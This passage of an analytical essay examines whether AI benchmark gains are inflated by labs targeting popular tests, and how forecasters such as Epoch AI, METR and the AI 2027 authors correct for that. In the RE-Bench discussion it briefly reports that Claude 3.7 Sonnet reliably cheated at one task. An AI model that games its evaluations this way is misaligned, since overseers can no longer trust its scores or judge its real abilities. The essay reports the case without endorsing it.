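A targeting bonus that began to grow in 2024 would produce this pattern. To explain the whole speed-up, the bonus would have to have grown by 7 points a year and reached about 12 points by the end of 2025. That is half the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, which seems too much given how well recent models do on private office tasks and on games with little commercial value. A smaller bonus is more plausible. If targeting supplied 3 of the 15 points a year and none of the earlier 8, true progress rose from 8 to 12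 points a year, an acceleration of 50% instead of 90%. If it also supplied 1 of the earlier 8, the true acceleration was about 70%. Nobody has measured the bonus, so these figures only show how much the estimated acceleration depends on its size.

The timing of the estimated break does not settle its cause. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. However, when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The true change could also have come somewhat earlier or later than estimated.

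Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted results from the following six months. On three measures (the capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index), two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

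Epoch AI attributes the speed-up to reasoning models but warns that several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out their reasoning and used more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which labs have "explicitly targeted for improvement" and where a program can check the answers. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in other fields.

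This explanation is compatible with a targeting bonus. Even when a gain in mathematics is real, part of it counts as a bonus if it raises an index that people read as a measure of general capability.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The result would be expected if the speed-up were largely confined to the kinds of task that developers trained for. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a moderate acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The limit on attempts may also prevent newer models from using a real skill, such as working through many failed versions.

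A single rate may hide large differences even within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An index with many such tasks would rise much faster than one with few.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the speed-up is real but temporary. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), he suggests that labs began to expand reinforcement learning very quickly in 2024 and cannot keep up that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly predicts that growth in time horizons will fall back in 2026 or 2027 from its current rate of about tenfold a year.

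A slowdown would fit both this account and a targeting bonus, since labs might have run out of cheap ways to expand training or might have collected most of the easy points on popular benchmarks. So far the index shows no clear slowdown. Epoch AI finds that it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A targeting bonus that was still growing steadily would also keep the line straight.

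### Ways to correct the trend

Several methods could remove part of the bonus, and each leaves something behind.

| Correction | What it removes | What it misses | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal preparation | Differences in practice | Leaked answers, and it can erase real gains in skill | Anyone who has the models' weights, otherwise the developer |
| Private tests | Copied questions and answers | Training on tasks of the same kind | Testing companies, or employers with unpublished work |
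| Altered tests | Memorised solutions to particular tasks | Training on tasks of the same kind | Anyone able to write and check new versions |
| Tests chosen in advance | Selection of tests after the results are known | Targeting of any test on a public list | Independent evaluators |
| Disclosure of training environments | Guesswork about which tests resemble the training | How far the training carries over | Developers, perhaps at the insistence of regulators or customers |
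| An explicit gap in a forecast | The assumption that a top score means a model can do the job | Gaps that nobody has thought of | Any forecaster |

To correct a rate, testers have to give the corrected test to old models as well as new ones. Suppose a new model scores 60 on a public test and 50 on a private one. The 10-point difference may only mean that the private test is harder. Comparing gains is much more informative. If an older model scored 45 and 38, the gain is 15 points on the public test and 12 on the private one. Testers can run a new test on downloadable models years after their release, but they can't run it on a closed model once its developer withdraws it. Organisations that track progress would therefore benefit from running closed models on a wide range of tests while they still can.

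Giving every model the same preparation before a test comes closest to removing the advantage of practice on a whole kind of task. In the experiment with 56 base models, this almost eliminated the newer models' advantage at a given amount of compute on two popular tests. It would be harder to do with reasoning models, because testers would have to run reinforcement learning until each model stopped improving. Collections such as SWE-rebench V2, which offer tens of thousands of free coding tasks, would help, but the computing would be expensive for large models. Testers should also measure performance on unrelated work before and after the preparation, to see whether it removed an unfair advantage or taught the older models a useful skill.

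Private and altered tests do less, because developers can still train on similar tasks, but outsiders can use them without a developer's help.

Evaluators who pick benchmarks after seeing the results can also make progress look fast, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing tests where scores jumped. To avoid this, they could list 100 tests from many fields in January, pick ten at random in December, and run the year's old and new models on those ten. Developers would then have to prepare for the whole list, as in the game that Truong and colleagues analysed. The result would still depend on the mix of fields in the list, so if 80 of the tests were about code, the average would mostly measure progress in code.

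The other methods would work better if developers disclosed their training environments. Ho and colleagues had to use developers' published scores to guess which benchmarks those developers had targeted. A list of training environments by type, with dates and numbers of tasks, would let researchers compare progress on heavily practised tasks with progress on the rest. It would be most useful if it also covered environments that a lab had bought but not yet used. Developers have a reason to refuse, since they pay large sums for environments and don't want rivals to copy their choices. Outsiders would also need a way to check that a list was complete.

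Of these options, choosing tests at random seems the most practical for estimating the rate of progress, because it requires nothing from developers beyond ordinary access to their models. For models with public weights, giving each model the same preparation before testing would be a good check on the estimate.

### Adding the gap to a forecast

A forecaster can also accept the benchmark trend and add time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast*, written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They wanted to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

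The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Its developers used five of the seven tasks and left out one of the others because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They treated the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts, and a curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed what a model with that score might still be unable to do and estimated how long each gap would take to close, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

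| Gap after saturation | Lifland (median months) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
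| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simple sums are only a rough guide, because the model draws each gap from a wide range and assumes that AI will speed up research. Lifland's version gave a median date of December 2028. FutureSearch used the same method and got January 2032, according to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, so most of the disagreement comes from judgements about the gaps.

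The third row is the most relevant to the dispute about targeting. Lifland says he had repeatedly seen surprising progress on tasks that are easy to evaluate, with less practical impact than he expected. Jurkovic looked at METR's data on "messy" tasks, which resemble real work more closely. On messy tasks that take a person under an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time. Models had passed that level on tidier tasks by November 2023, 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Jurkovic chose a smaller gap of 3 months because he expected a model that could handle very long projects to have already closed much of the lag.

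Researchers could test whether the bonus is growing by tracking this lag over time. If the lag grew from 7 months to 10 over a year, messy tasks would have advanced only as much in twelve months as tidy tasks do in nine, and the tidy trend would overstate their progress by a third. If the lag stayed at 7 months, both kinds of task would be improving at the same pace. Correcting by a fixed gap, like those in the table, accounts for scores that are too high, but the correction becomes too small if the bonus keeps growing.

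*Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once models have closed the ones they listed. The row for unlisted gaps is meant to cover this, but its estimates range from 3 months to almost 15, with little evidence for choosing between them. Mistakes in the rest of the model can matter just as much. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in how it handled AI's effect on research speed, which had changed the median date by about nine months. A separate revision in May 2025 had already moved Lifland's median to March 2030.

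The approach still has the advantage that anyone can see and replace its assumptions. Lifland gave it more weight than a second model in the same forecast. That second model extended METR's time-horizon trend and allowed for the gaps by requiring a longer horizon.

### What the AI 2027 forecasters use now

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one based on METR's time horizon. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. The new model combines the separate gaps into a single number, the time horizon such an AI would need, and Kokotajlo was unsure whether that was one month or 100 years. The forecast also depends heavily on METR's data. Within three months, his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a new version of METR's test suite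 and results from newer models among the reasons.

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and less to revenue and time horizons. Uplift is a field result, so a benchmark bonus does not enter it directly. In the simplest version of the model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

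months left = d · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for today's uplift (U), 20 for the uplift at full automation (U*) and 5 months for the doubling time (d), which give about 21 months. He treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, based on METR's second trial. Using that value with the same doubling time gives about 44 months.

The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project accepts that the employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. If people always report three times the true gain above 1, for example, the growth rate is unaffected. This is the same reasoning as for a constant targeting bonus, applied to percentages instead of points. However,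 the earlier figure is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so a change in who answers or in how the company averages their answers can look like a change in uplift.

Revenue avoids the problem of self-reports, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. In the model, revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's index. If a growing share of those points came from targeting, each point should add less revenue than before, unless customers valued the targeted skills just as much.

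The project's three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. However, the group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. In December 2025 he wrote that he would rather have a high-quality uplift study every six months. Such a series is difficult to produce because METR has trouble finding developers who will work without AI.
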